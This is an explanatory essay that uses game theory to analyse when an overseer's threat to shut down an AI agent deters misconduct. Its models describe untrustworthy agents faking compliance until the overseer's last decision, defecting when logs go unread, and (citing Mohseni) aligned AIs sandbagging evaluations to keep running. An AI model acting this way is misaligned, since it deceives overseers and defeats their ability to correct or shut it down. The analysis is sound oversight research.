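# When is an overseer's threat to shut down an AI credible, if its trustworthiness shows only in use?

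## What makes a threat credible when the other side's character is hidden?

Deterrence means keeping others from doing something by making them expect a penalty if they do it. It works only if they believe the penalty will follow. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, the standard test of a threat's credibility is whether whoever makes it would prefer to carry it out when the time came. Economists developed this test on price wars, and strategists argued over much the same problem with nuclear retaliation. The test also applies to the newer threat of shutting down an artificial intelligence (AI) system if it misbehaves.

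Suppose a firm lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, pay its suppliers. The agent did well in trials, but nobody at the firm knows whether it will follow the rules when handling real money, so the firm announces that it will switch the agent off at the first breach. Six months later, after moving its payments clerks to other work, the firm finds in its logs that the agent has sent money to an unapproved account. Switching the agent off would cause weeks of late payments, while keeping it would risk a worse breach. If the firm would rather keep the agent, its threat was not credible, and an agent able to predict that decision had no reason to heed the threat.

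The firm in this story is the *overseer*, whoever decides to deploy an AI and can later shut it down. A developer or a regulator could also fill this role. The agent either *complies* with the overseer's rules or *defects*, breaking them for its own gain. Shutting it down after deployment is called *exit*. By then the costs of deployment are sunk, so the overseer cannot recover them whether it shuts the agent down or keeps it running. Using the words "gain" and "choice" for an AI doesn't require a view about machine minds. It assumes only that the agent's behavior depends on the consequences it predicts. If that is false, even a credible threat cannot deter it.

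### Reasoning from the last move

The firm and its agent take turns, and the firm sees what the agent did before deciding. Game theorists draw such a game as a tree, with a branch for each possible move. Each path ends with a payoff for each player, a number that measures how much that player values the outcome. A strategy specifies a move for every point in the tree at which the player might have to act, including points that play never reaches. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

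The standard example of an empty threat comes from the German economist Reinhard Selten, who in 1978 described a chain store with branches in twenty towns and a possible competitor in each. One town is enough to show the problem. In the account that Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, gives of it, the competitor first decides whether to open a shop. If it stays out, the chain store keeps its monopoly and has nothing to decide. If it enters, the chain store can share the market peacefully or start a price war. The usual payoffs are these:

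| Competitor | Chain store | Competitor's payoff | Chain store's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | (no decision) | 1 | 5 |
| Enters | Shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Enters | Starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

The exact numbers do not matter, as Trockel points out, so long as each player ranks the outcomes in this order.

Backward induction solves the game by starting at the last decision. Once the competitor has entered, the chain store gets 2 if it shares the market and 0 if it doesn't, so it shares. The competitor can work this out beforehand, so it enters and gets 2 instead of staying out and getting 1.

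Suppose the chain store announces that it will fight anyone who enters. If the competitor believes this, it stays out, since 1 is better than 0, and the chain store collects 5 without fighting. This is also a Nash equilibrium. The competitor cannot gain by entering against a store that plans to fight, and the store cannot gain by changing a plan it never has to carry out. Because the competitor stays out, Nash equilibrium does not test whether fighting would be the store's best choice if the competitor did enter. The teaching chapter *Subgame Perfection* describes such equilibria as resting on "off-path promises that would never actually be honoured".

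Selten's remedy, introduced in a 1965 article on a model of oligopoly, was subgame perfection. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single decision point, contains everything that can follow, and could stand as a game of its own. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The chain store's decision after entry is a subgame, and there fighting earns it less than sharing, so the equilibrium with the threat is not subgame perfect.

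Some economic models relied on threats that fail this test. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, noted that most models of firms scaring off rivals had one incumbent facing one entrant, and that if the entrant came in anyway, the incumbent would typically do better by sharing the market. If everyone knows everyone's payoffs, reasoning backward from the last of Selten's twenty towns shows that the store will share the market in every town. That result need not hold when entrants are unsure of the store's payoffs and the store can build a reputation.

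The firm's announcement that it will shut down an agent for breaking a rule has the same weakness as a threat to start a price war if a rival enters the market. If the agent knows the firm would rather keep it running than shut it down, it will break the rule whenever it gains by doing so. How bad shutdown would be for the agent makes no difference, because the firm won't carry it out.

### Threats, warnings and commitments

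The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) distinguishes threats from warnings in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, though ordinary speech calls both "threats". In his strict sense, a threat announces an act that the speaker would plainly prefer not to perform if the occasion came, while a warning announces one that the speaker would have good reason to perform anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is warning him, but if she says she will shoot him, she is threatening him. Schelling's most extreme case is a man who threatens to blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window. The companion knows that he won't do it unless he has somehow left himself no choice.

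By a commitment, Schelling meant giving up one's own freedom to act otherwise, in a way the other side can see. A house buyer commits himself when he makes a final offer and binds himself to a heavy penalty if he ever raises it. The seller can then only take the price or lose the sale. The buyer has fixed his action in advance, whereas someone who makes a threat fixes how he will respond to what the other side does first. A threat in the strict sense therefore needs a commitment behind it, or at least the appearance of one.

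In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling argued that a threat fails unless the threatener can "rearrange or display his own incentives" to show that he would want to carry it out when the time came. A warning requires only display, because the speaker already has the incentive. To make a threat credible, he must first change his incentives through a commitment. His announcement then becomes a warning too, because he really would do what he says. The modern term "credible threat" covers both warnings that were true all along and threats that a commitment has made true.

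On this account, a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the other side. Schelling gives the example of a driver who threatens to smash an old car with his new one, which may well work if the other driver believes him. Likewise, the firm's threat can be credible even if shutdown would hurt the firm more than the agent. Its credibility depends on whether the firm, after a breach, would rather shut down or carry on. A bigger threat also doesn't always deter better, because its size can make it hard to believe. Prison for overtime parking would deter people if they believed in it, but such a severe punishment is hard to believe in.

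Whether the firm's announcement is a threat or a warning depends on what the firm would think of its agent after a breach. If the payment to the wrong account convinced the firm that the agent was untrustworthy, it would want to get rid of the agent. The announcement would then be a warning, and the only difficulty would be getting the agent to believe it. If the firm would instead blame the payment on a glitch in a sound system, it would prefer to keep the agent, and the announcement would be an empty threat. The chain store doesn't have this problem, because everyone knows its profit from a price war, and that profit doesn't depend on what kind of competitor has moved in.

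### A good whose quality shows only in use

Ideally the firm would find out what the agent is like before relying on it, as buyers can with many products. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished goods whose quality buyers can judge by inspection before they pay, such as a coat they can try on in the store, from what he called experience goods, whose quality they learn only by using them. Tinned fish is an experience good because a shopper has to buy and open a tin to taste it.

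Developers can test an AI for as long as they like before release, but a test directly shows only how the agent behaves in the test. The firm wants to know how it will behave in use, when it has real permissions and could gain from a breach. A trustworthy agent behaves the same way in both settings. An untrustworthy one has little to gain from breaking rules in a trial with pretend money and much to lose, since a firm that sees a bad result will not deploy it. If it can tell a trial from real use, it will pass too, and the firm will learn little from the result.

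This argument applies when the same agent, following the same aims, could behave well in the trial and badly later. It does not apply to faults that show up in any setting. An agent that misreads invoices will misread them in the trial too, so a careful buyer can check for such faults as with any ordinary product. The argument also fails for an untrustworthy agent that cannot recognise a test.

The shopper learns what the fish tastes like by eating it, but the firm may use an agent for months without learning whether it is trustworthy. An untrustworthy agent that takes the threat of shutdown seriously will comply during use too.

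### Types and Bayes' rule

A model of such a game has to include what the firm doesn't know about the agent. For a long time nobody had a good way to do that, because the players' beliefs about each other form an infinite regress. The agent's best move depends on what the firm believes about the agent. The firm's best response depends partly on what it thinks the agent expects, which depends on what the agent thinks the firm believes, and so on.

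Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided the regress of beliefs about beliefs by adding an opening move by "nature", a lottery that settles everything the players might be unsure of. Each player learns only the part of the result that concerns them, which Harsanyi called the player's type. All players know the lottery's odds, so each can use them to work out what any other player should believe. Harsanyi also offered a second reading, in which chance draws each player from an imaginary population of mixed types. His example was two competing firms that don't know each other's costs.

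The second reading suits AI rather well. A developer's training might have produced various agents that would all have passed the firm's trials with the same marks. Some of these agents are trustworthy and some are not, and the firm cannot tell which one it has. If 60 in 100 are trustworthy, the firm's *prior trust*, its probability before use that its agent is trustworthy, is *p* = 0.6.

Harsanyi's device requires that the agent know its own type and that both sides know the figure of 0.6. The second requirement is strong, since a firm may have no settled opinion about its agent, let alone one the agent could guess. Harsanyi assumed for most of his analysis that the players' probabilities were consistent in this way, though he later considered games in which they are not.

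It also matters which player has the hidden type. When Milgrom and Roberts revised Selten's game, they made the competitors slightly unsure about the chain store, which is the player making the threat. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give the hidden type to the human, who holds the off switch. She sends a robot examples of her preferences, and the robot then acts at once, does nothing, or leaves the decision to her, in which case she may switch it off. The robot wants whatever she wants, and they found that it will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her wishes. The firm's agent, by contrast, may want something different from what the firm wants, and the hidden type belongs to the agent, which is the party under threat.

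What the firm learns from watching the agent follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose that a trustworthy agent always complies and that an untrustworthy one complies half the time in its first month. Out of 100 agents, 60 are trustworthy and all 60 comply. Of the 40 untrustworthy ones, 20 comply. So 80 agents get through the month without a breach, and 60 of those are trustworthy:

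P(trustworthy | complied) = (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75

A month without a breach raises the firm's trust from 0.6 to 0.75. A breach would lower it to zero, since in this example only untrustworthy agents commit breaches.

If untrustworthy agents instead comply all the time, all 100 agents get through the month, 60 of them trustworthy, and the firm's trust stays at 0.6. The clean record that was good evidence before is no longer evidence of trustworthiness. The strength of such evidence depends on what an untrustworthy agent would have done. That depends on how the agent expects the firm to respond, and the firm's response depends on its beliefs, so strategies and beliefs have to be solved for together.

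### Equilibrium with beliefs

Subgame perfection cannot rule out empty threats here. A subgame has to begin at a single point in the game tree, but a firm that discovers a breach does not know whether it is at the point where a trustworthy agent has slipped or the one where an untrustworthy agent has cheated. Game theorists call a group of points that the player to move cannot tell apart an information set. No subgame begins inside this one, so subgame perfection does not test what the firm plans to do there.

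Perfect Bayesian equilibrium closes the gap by making beliefs part of the solution. It consists of a strategy for each player together with a belief at each information set, meaning a probability for each point in it. Several versions are in circulation. According to Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, all of them share two requirements:

1. *Sequential rationality.* At every information set, the player who moves there chooses what is best for her from that point on, given her beliefs and the other players' strategies.
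2. *Bayes' rule on the path.* At every information set that play reaches with positive probability when everyone follows their strategy, beliefs follow from those strategies and the prior by Bayes' rule.

Sequential rationality rules out empty threats by the firm, as subgame perfection did for the chain store. The firm can plan to shut the agent down after a breach only if it would prefer to do so given the beliefs it would hold at that moment. The second requirement constrains those beliefs, but only for events that can occur in equilibrium.

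Now suppose the threat works perfectly and both types comply. A breach then has probability zero, so applying Bayes' rule after one would mean dividing zero by zero, and the firm may hold any belief. It might reason that only an untrustworthy agent would commit a breach, and shut the agent down. It might equally reason that a glitch can strike any agent, keep its belief at 0.6, and perhaps carry on. If it would carry on, an untrustworthy agent that stood to gain from a breach would foresee this and commit one, so universal compliance would not be an equilibrium. Universal compliance therefore depends on the firm's off-path beliefs, meaning what it would believe after an event that never happens in equilibrium.

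Textbooks often say that beliefs should follow Bayes' rule "where applicable". Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, complains that applied work leaves the phrase ambiguous, and shows how strange the results can be. In his example, a fair coin sets a state to 0 or 1. A sender who has not seen the coin chooses a test that will report on the state to a receiver, who then decides whether to act. If she acts, she gains 1 in state 1 and loses 2 in state 0. The sender wants her to act in either state. His best test always reports 1 in state 1, and reports 1 half the time in state 0. After a report of 1, the receiver puts the chance of state 1 at two thirds, which makes her just willing to act.

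One would expect the sender to choose that test. But the weakest version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which puts no limit on off-path beliefs, also allows an equilibrium in which he chooses a test that reveals the state completely. He keeps to that choice because the receiver would treat a switch to the other test, followed by a report of 1, as proof that the state is 0. This belief makes no sense, since the sender never saw the coin and his choice of test could not reveal anything about it. Merotto and Wolitzky add that this version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium does not even guarantee subgame perfection.

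*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) sets a stricter standard for off-path beliefs. They must be the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives when every player makes every possible mistake with a tiny probability, as those probabilities shrink to zero. Mistakes at different information sets must be independent, so a player who sees one surprising move may not take it as a sign that someone else has made another.

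This rules out Watson's odd equilibrium in a version of his game with finitely many tests, but it does little to help the firm. Unlike the sender, the agent knows the hidden fact, so a breach may reveal something about it, and the definition doesn't specify how often each type makes mistakes. Suppose untrustworthy agents breach by mistake once in 100 cases and trustworthy ones once in 10,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an agent caught in a breach is trustworthy is then about 0.015. If the two rates are swapped, the chance is 0.993. As mistakes become rarer, the first figure can go to zero and the second to one, and sequential equilibrium allows either. To choose between them, the firm would need to know how often trustworthy AI systems make mistakes compared with untrustworthy ones, which no equilibrium concept can tell it.

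## When does an AI believe that it will be shut down?

The firm could not tell from a breach which kind of agent it had, because either kind might have committed it. If trustworthy agents never break a rule, a breach shows that the agent is untrustworthy, and the game becomes small enough to solve completely. This game combines standard parts of economic theory, though no single paper sets it out in this form. Camerer and Weigelt, in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had laboratory subjects play a similar game. One player decides whether to lend, the other then repays or reneges, and there is a small chance that the borrower prefers to repay. The firm's decision to deploy is like the decision to lend.

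### The moves and the payoffs

Play goes like this:

1. Chance makes the agent trustworthy with probability *p*, and only the agent learns the result.
2. The firm deploys the agent or leaves it on the shelf.
3. A deployed agent complies or defects, and the firm sees which, without error. A trustworthy agent always complies.
4. The firm keeps the agent or shuts it down for good.
5. If the firm keeps the agent, it uses it once more and the game ends. A trustworthy agent behaves well in this last period. An untrustworthy one misbehaves, since the firm has no decision left with which to punish it.

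The firm's payoffs count only what follows its decision to keep or shut down, because whatever happened earlier is the same either way. Keeping a trustworthy agent is worth *a* to the firm, and keeping an untrustworthy one is worth *b*, which is lower. Shutting down is worth *s*, the *exit value*, which includes any replacement and the cost of stopping. An untrustworthy agent gets *g* from a breach now and *v* from staying in use, including whatever it gains by misbehaving at the end. With made-up numbers, the possible results are these:

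| Agent's conduct | Firm's response | Untrustworthy agent gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Keeps it | *v* = 5 | *a* = 10 if it is trustworthy, *b* = −6 if not |
| Complies | Shuts it down | 0 | *s* = −2 |
| Defects | Keeps it | *g* + *v* = 7 | *b* = −6 |
| Defects | Shuts it down | *g* = 2 | *s* = −2 |

The firm gets 0 if it doesn't deploy the agent. Prior trust is 0.6, as before. In practice *s* and *b* depend on how much people have come to rely on the agent, but we treat them as constants for now.

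### The shutdown threshold

Backward induction starts with the firm's decision in step 4. Suppose that after seeing what the agent did, the firm puts the chance that it is trustworthy at *q*. Keeping the agent is then worth *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* on average, and shutting it down is worth *s*. Shutting down is better when *q* is below

q* = (s − b) / (a − b)

This is the *shutdown threshold*, which in the example is (−2 + 6) / (10 + 6) = 0.25. The firm loses 12 if it shuts down a trustworthy agent and saves 4 if it shuts down an untrustworthy one, so it will keep an agent that it thinks is probably untrustworthy, as long as it thinks the chance that the agent is trustworthy is above one in four.

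In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the human's choice also depends on a belief threshold. A shutdown in that model lasts one round and carries no penalty, and the human's belief can cross the threshold as evidence builds up over many rounds. The firm has a harder decision because it sees the agent's conduct only once and cannot undo a shutdown.

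### When even proof of guilt changes nothing

Suppose that stopping the agent would cost the firm 8 instead of 2, so that *s* = −8. Even an agent known to be untrustworthy is worth −6, which is better than −8. The formula gives a threshold of −0.125, and no probability is that low. The firm will therefore keep the agent whatever it has done.

An untrustworthy agent that knows this gets 7 by defecting and 5 by complying, so it defects. This is the same empty threat as the chain store's, and it arises whenever *s* is below *b*. The usual ways of strengthening a threat don't help. The firm already sees every breach perfectly and would do nothing about it, so better monitoring would change nothing. A harsher shutdown wouldn't deter the agent either, because even with *v* at 500 it would get 502 by defecting and 500 by complying.

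Such a firm might still be right to deploy the agent, because an agent that it never shuts down is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−6) = 3.6 on average, less the damage from the first breach. But the firm would be betting on the agent's character, and the threat would not improve the chance of a good outcome.

If *s* and *b* are exactly equal, the firm doesn't care whether it keeps a proven offender, and the theory allows either choice. Deterrence then depends on which choice the agent expects the firm to make.

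### When the threat works and the firm learns nothing

With the original numbers, the firm gets −2 from shutting down a known offender and −6 from keeping it. No branch of this game tree has a trustworthy agent committing a breach, so a breach proves the agent untrustworthy even if nobody expected one. The firm will therefore shut down an agent that commits a breach.

The firm keeps an agent that complies. Trustworthy agents always comply, so compliance can't lower the firm's trust, which starts at 0.6, above the threshold of 0.25. An untrustworthy agent therefore complies, because it gets 5 for complying and 2 for defecting. Apart from ties, this is the only equilibrium whenever *s* is above *b*, *p* is above *q\** and *v* is above *g*.

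Because both types of agent behave well in the first period, the firm's trust stays at 0.6. Of 100 agents that the firm keeps, 40 are untrustworthy and will misbehave in the last period. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, the slides for an MIT game theory class, calls this a *pooling* equilibrium. In a *separating* equilibrium, the types act differently and so reveal which type they are. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied when someone of uncertain motives gains by exploiting a reputation for reliability. An untrustworthy agent gains by doing so once the firm has made its last decision. The threat of shutdown delays misconduct until then but doesn't change the agent's character.

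Deployment is still worthwhile at this level of trust, because its average value of 3.6 is more than the 0 the firm gets by not deploying the agent. More generally, deployment is worthwhile when 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) is positive, which requires *p* to be above 0.375. If *p* is between 0.25 and 0.375, the firm would refuse to deploy the agent but would keep it if it were already running.

All this assumes the firm can watch the agent for free. Wolitzky also covers a model by the economist Tommaso Denti in which the observer has to pay to see what the other player did. Perfect deterrence would then not last. If every agent complied, the firm would learn nothing from the logs, so it would stop paying someone to read them, and untrustworthy agents could defect unseen.

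In a simple version of the firm's case, suppose that reading the logs costs 0.08, catching an untrustworthy agent that defects saves 4, and 40% of agents are untrustworthy. Reading then breaks even if one in twenty untrustworthy agents defects (0.4 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.08). The firm reads the logs 40% of the time, so an untrustworthy agent gets 5 whether it complies or defects (2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5) and is willing to do either. The breach rate approaches zero as the cost of reading falls, so perfect deterrence is a fair approximation for an agent whose conduct costs little to check.

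### When good conduct is not enough

Now suppose that the firm's trust is only 0.1. Perhaps it learned, after deploying the agent, that most agents from the same developer had gone wrong elsewhere. The payoffs haven't changed, so the firm would still shut down an offender, and an untrustworthy agent would still rather stay in use than commit one breach. But the firm no longer wants to keep an agent merely because it has behaved.

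In equilibrium, untrustworthy agents can neither all comply nor all defect. If they all complied, compliance would leave the firm's trust at 0.1, below the threshold, and the firm would shut them all down. An agent would then earn nothing by complying and 2 by defecting, so it would defect. If they all defected, only trustworthy agents would comply, so the firm would keep any agent that complied. An untrustworthy agent could then earn 5 by complying, more than the 2 it gets by defecting.

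The solution is a *mixed strategy*, in which a player chooses at random with set probabilities. A player will do so only when the options are equally good, and that condition pins the numbers down. For the firm to be indifferent after good conduct, its trust must rise to exactly *q\**. If untrustworthy agents comply with probability *m*, Bayes' rule requires

p / (p + (1 − p)m) = q*, so m = p(1 − q*) / ((1 − p)q*)

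With *p* = 0.1 and *q\** = 0.25, *m* is 0.075 / 0.225, or one third. The agent is indifferent when its chance of staying in use after complying, multiplied by *v*, equals *g*. So the firm keeps a compliant agent with probability *g*/*v* = 2/5 = 0.4.

For example, out of 100 agents, 10 are trustworthy and comply. Of the other 90, 30 comply and 60 defect, and the firm shuts down the 60. One in four of the 40 that complied is trustworthy, which is exactly the share at which the firm is indifferent between keeping an agent and shutting it down. It keeps 16 of the 40, of which only 4 are trustworthy on average. It shuts down the other 24, though they have done nothing wrong, and on average 6 of them are trustworthy.

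Neither side has to choose at random. A third of the untrustworthy agents may simply be a more cautious type. On the firm's side, it is enough that agents put their chances of surviving at 40% if they behave well, perhaps because they cannot predict who at the firm will make the decision.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) uses the same arithmetic in its version of Selten's chain-store game. Entrants think the store might be "strong", meaning that it enjoys price wars, and a weak store sometimes fights to pass for a strong one. In the paper's worked example, there are three towns to go and entrants believe the store has a 1 in 10 chance of being strong. A weak store then fights with probability one third. Seeing it fight raises the entrants' belief to one quarter, at which the next entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out. These figures match the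 agent's exactly, but the roles are reversed, because in the chain-store game the player who makes the threat is the one hiding its type.

The mixing has two unintuitive results. First, making shutdown worse for the agent does not change how often it defects. If *v* doubles to 10, the firm's chance of keeping a compliant agent falls from 0.4 to 0.2, but untrustworthy agents still comply one third of the time. Second, making shutdown better for the firm causes more breaches. If *s* rises from −2 to 2, the threshold rises to 0.5, and the share of untrustworthy agents that comply drops from a third to a ninth. The firm now needs more confidence that an agent is trustworthy to keep it, so fewer untrustworthy agents can comply before the firm stops wanting to keep any compliant agent.

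A firm with trust of 0.1 would not have deployed the agent unless the first period's work was worth at least 2 on average. It gets −2 from shutting down offenders and is indifferent about the rest, so the game is worth −2 to it. Regulators could end up in this position more easily, since they may have to oversee an agent that somebody else deployed.

### When the prize is worth the punishment

A threat of shutdown can be believable and still fail to deter defection. Suppose the gain from a breach is 7 instead of 2, and trust is back at 0.6. An untrustworthy agent then defects even though it knows that the firm will shut it down, because even a guaranteed place in the last period is worth only 5. The result is a separating equilibrium, in which one period of use reveals which agents are trustworthy, and the firm keeps those and shuts down the rest.

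The same thing can happen without a large prize if *v* is small. An agent that expects its developer to replace it next month loses little if it is shut down now. Making shutdown worse for the agent helps only when the agent already believes the threat but finds the penalty too light.

Failed deterrence has an advantage because untrustworthy agents expose themselves by committing a breach, and the firm no longer keeps them. Before subtracting the harm from those breaches, the firm now gets 10 from each trustworthy agent and −2 from each of the rest, an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2. It got only 3.6 when the threat worked, because it kept the untrustworthy 40% and each of them cost it 4 more. If a breach does less than 4 worth of damage, the firm would rather see it happen. If the breach empties the firm's bank account, the firm would much rather have an untrustworthy agent that behaves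 for now.

In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole describe the same two benefits of elections. Voters do not know whether an official shares their aims, but they can keep or replace her after one term. The prospect of re-election may make an official with other aims behave well, and the vote may remove such officials. The firm can't get both benefits from the same agent in the same period, because an agent that behaves well under the threat looks trustworthy and the firm has no reason to remove it.

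### The double condition

Suppose the agent expects a higher probability of staying in use if it complies than if it defects. It complies when the difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by *v*, is at least *g*. In the example, the difference must be at least *g*/*v* = 0.4.

The threat of shutdown doesn't have to be certain to deter an agent. If the agent is sure that good conduct will keep it in use, a 40% chance of shutdown after a breach is enough. But even certain shutdown after a breach won't deter an agent that expects to be shut down anyway. The agent has to believe both that the firm may well shut it down after a breach and that the firm won't do so without one.

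For the firm to behave in that way of its own accord, shutting down must be optimal after a breach and keeping must be optimal after good conduct. When good conduct has revealed nothing, this double condition puts the exit value between two limits:

b ≤ s ≤ pa + (1 − p)b

In the example, *s* has to lie between −6 and 3.6. Below −6 the firm would keep a proven offender, and above 3.6 it would shut down even an agent with a clean record rather than keep taking the risk.

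Proposals to make AI easier to switch off are mostly about the lower limit, but a firm can also make its AI too easy to replace. If it arranges a standby replacement so good that *s* is 6, the threshold rises to 0.75, above the firm's trust of 0.6, and only half of the untrustworthy agents comply. If the replacement is better than even a trustworthy agent, with *s* above 10, the firm will switch whatever happens, and every untrustworthy agent will take what it can get before then. The firm may still be better off with the replacement, but its threat will deter less.

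The same problem arises in international relations. According to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, most scholars in that field explain successful coercion by credible threats and neglect the assurance that a state which gives in will be left alone. The target has to believe both. A strong state can have trouble making the assurance believable, because others may expect a state that can punish easily to do so whether or not they meet its demands. A firm with a high exit value is in the same position.

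Raising trust, *p*, from 0.6 to 0.8 lifts the upper limit from 3.6 to 6.8, which makes the firm's promise to keep a well-behaved agent more believable. The lower limit stays at −6 because in this game a breach destroys all trust, however much there was.

### When a trustworthy agent would break the rule

That last result depends on trustworthy agents never breaking rules, and rules are sometimes wrong. Suppose the firm forbids its agent to pay any account that isn't on an approved list. A supplier has changed banks, the new account is genuine, and a factory will stop if the parts don't arrive. A trustworthy agent that cares about the firm's real interests would like to make the payment, so it too now gains from breaking the rule. Say it gains 1, while an untrustworthy agent, which has its own reasons for using unapproved accounts, still gains 2. Staying in use is worth 5 to either agent.

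The firm sees that money has gone to an unapproved account, but it doesn't know that the rule was mistaken or which kind of agent broke it. With trust at 0.6, the game now has two equilibria in which neither side randomises.

In one equilibrium, both types obey. The firm would treat a breach as a sign of bad character and shut the agent down, so a trustworthy agent would lose 5 to gain 1 by disobeying. It therefore leaves the supplier unpaid. Because neither type disobeys, the firm's belief after a breach is off-path, and any probability below 0.25 that the agent is trustworthy supports the equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson found that such beliefs were also only partly constrained in the chain-store game. At one point in their example, entrants who saw an unexpected surrender could assign any probability below one sixteenth to the store being strong.

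Maskin and Tirole call the equivalent behaviour in politics pandering. When officials care enough about staying in office, and voters won't find out before the election whether a decision was right, even an official who shares the voters' aims picks the popular action over the one she knows is better. They also describe a model by Stephen Morris in which an adviser who wants exactly what his listener wants holds back the truth because saying it might make him look racist. A trustworthy agent that follows a bad rule to protect its record does much the same, so the firm gets obedience but loses the benefit of what the agent knew about the supplier.

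Voters can reduce pandering if they learn the facts in time. In Maskin and Tirole's model, officials always choose the right action if they care strongly about holding office and voters are likely enough to discover before the election which action was right. For the firm, this would mean investigating whether the payment was justified before deciding what to do with the agent.

In the other equilibrium, both types break the rule and the firm keeps them running. Because both types do it, a breach is no evidence of an agent's type. The firm's trust stays at 0.6, well above the threshold, so it has no reason to shut the agent down. Each type gains from the breach and still operates in the last period, so neither would want to comply, whatever the firm might infer from compliance.

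Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, describes a case of this kind. Humans would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was. If such AIs are not too common and lose little enough by hiding their capability, all of them, including the aligned ones, deliberately do badly when humans evaluate them, because they value continuing to operate. Concealment is then not a sign of misalignment. Mohseni's humans object to capability itself, whereas the firm would keep a trustworthy agent if it could recognise one.

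So the firm's payoffs and its trust can be exactly the same in both equilibria, but its threat is credible in one and not in the other because everyone expects a breach to mean something different in each.

### Which kind of agent would risk it?

One way to choose between such equilibria is to ask which beliefs would be reasonable after a breach. Kreps and Wilson did this for price wars. With two towns left and a two-thirds chance that the store is strong, they found an equilibrium in which both strong and weak stores give in to the first entrant. A strong store would like to fight, but the next entrant would take fighting as a sign of weakness and lower its estimate of the chance that the store is strong to a quarter. Kreps and Wilson thought this silly, since a strong store is at least as likely to fight as a weak one, and they ruled it out by requiring that fighting never make a store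 look weaker. That works for price wars because everyone knows which kind of store is more willing to fight. When a rule may be mistaken, it isn't obvious which kind of agent is more willing to break it.

A more general test is the *intuitive criterion*, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. Under this criterion, the observer rules out any type that could not gain from the surprising move, however favourably the observer responded. A trustworthy agent has no wish to break a sensible rule and would lose by doing so even if the firm kept the agent, so the breach must come from an untrustworthy agent. The criterion cannot show which type broke a mistaken rule, because both types would gain from a breach if the firm let it pass.

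The stricter criterion known as D1, set out in Cho and Sobel's *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games* (1990), compares how much risk each type would run by making a move that nobody makes in equilibrium. Each type has a set of responses to that move that would leave it at least as well off as in the equilibrium. If every response in one type's set would make some other type strictly better off, an observer who sees the move should put no probability on the first type.

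The firm has only two responses, so each list is a range of probabilities. Start from the equilibrium in which both types obey and get 5, and suppose that the firm would keep an offender with probability *r*:

- An untrustworthy agent gains from a breach if 2 + 5*r* is more than 5, which means that *r* is above 0.6.
- A trustworthy agent gains if 1 + 5*r* is more than 5, which means that *r* is above 0.8.

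Any chance of survival high enough to make the trustworthy agent willing to breach is more than high enough for the untrustworthy one. If the chance is between 0.6 and 0.8, only the untrustworthy agent would breach. Under D1, the firm therefore attributes a breach to an untrustworthy agent. It would shut that agent down, and both types know this, so universal obedience satisfies D1.

Now suppose the stakes for the factory are higher, so that the trustworthy agent gains 3 from paying. It would take the risk if *r* were above 0.4, while the untrustworthy agent still needs *r* to be above 0.6. Under D1, the firm must now assume that an agent that breaks the rule is trustworthy, so it would keep that agent. Untrustworthy agents could then break the rule safely too. D1 therefore rules out universal obedience, and of the two equilibria only the one in which every agent breaks the rule remains.

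In general, a type will risk a breach when *r* is above 1 − *g*/*v*, so D1 attributes the breach to whichever type has the larger ratio of what it gains, *g*, to how much it values staying in use, *v*. If a trustworthy agent gains only 1 from the payment but values staying in use at 2, its ratio is 0.5, against 0.4 for the untrustworthy agent, and the firm should take a breach as a sign of trustworthiness. This is a problem for developers who want their trustworthy systems not to care much about staying in use. If a trustworthy system minds being shut down less, the firm has more reason to attribute a breach to it, which makes a breach safer for an untrustworthy agent.

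D1 never rules out the equilibrium in which both types break the rule. Compliance is the unexpected move there, and no response by the firm could make an agent better off for complying, so the test has nothing to compare. When the untrustworthy agent is more tempted, both equilibria pass the test. In that case there is also a third equilibrium, in which untrustworthy agents always break the rule, trustworthy agents sometimes do, and the firm sometimes leaves a breach unpunished. The payoffs alone don't determine which of the three will occur.

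Theorists have proposed several tests stricter than D1, but they make no difference in this game. Cho and Sobel proved that D1 is as strong as two of the main ones, universal divinity and "never a weak best response", in games where every type ranks the observer's responses in the same way. This game has only two responses, so it meets that condition if every type prefers to stay in use.

Wolitzky attributes a more serious objection to Joseph Stiglitz. Tests of this kind imagine that the agent accompanies its breach with a speech arguing that only a certain sort of agent would have dared. If agents can make such speeches, the speeches and the firm's reactions to them ought to be moves in the game. The reasoning also fails in the factory example. The firm keeps the offender because it infers that only a trustworthy agent would have taken the chance, but once the firm keeps offenders, both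 types defect and the inference is false. The firm still keeps the agent, but only because the firm's original trust of 0.6 was high enough.

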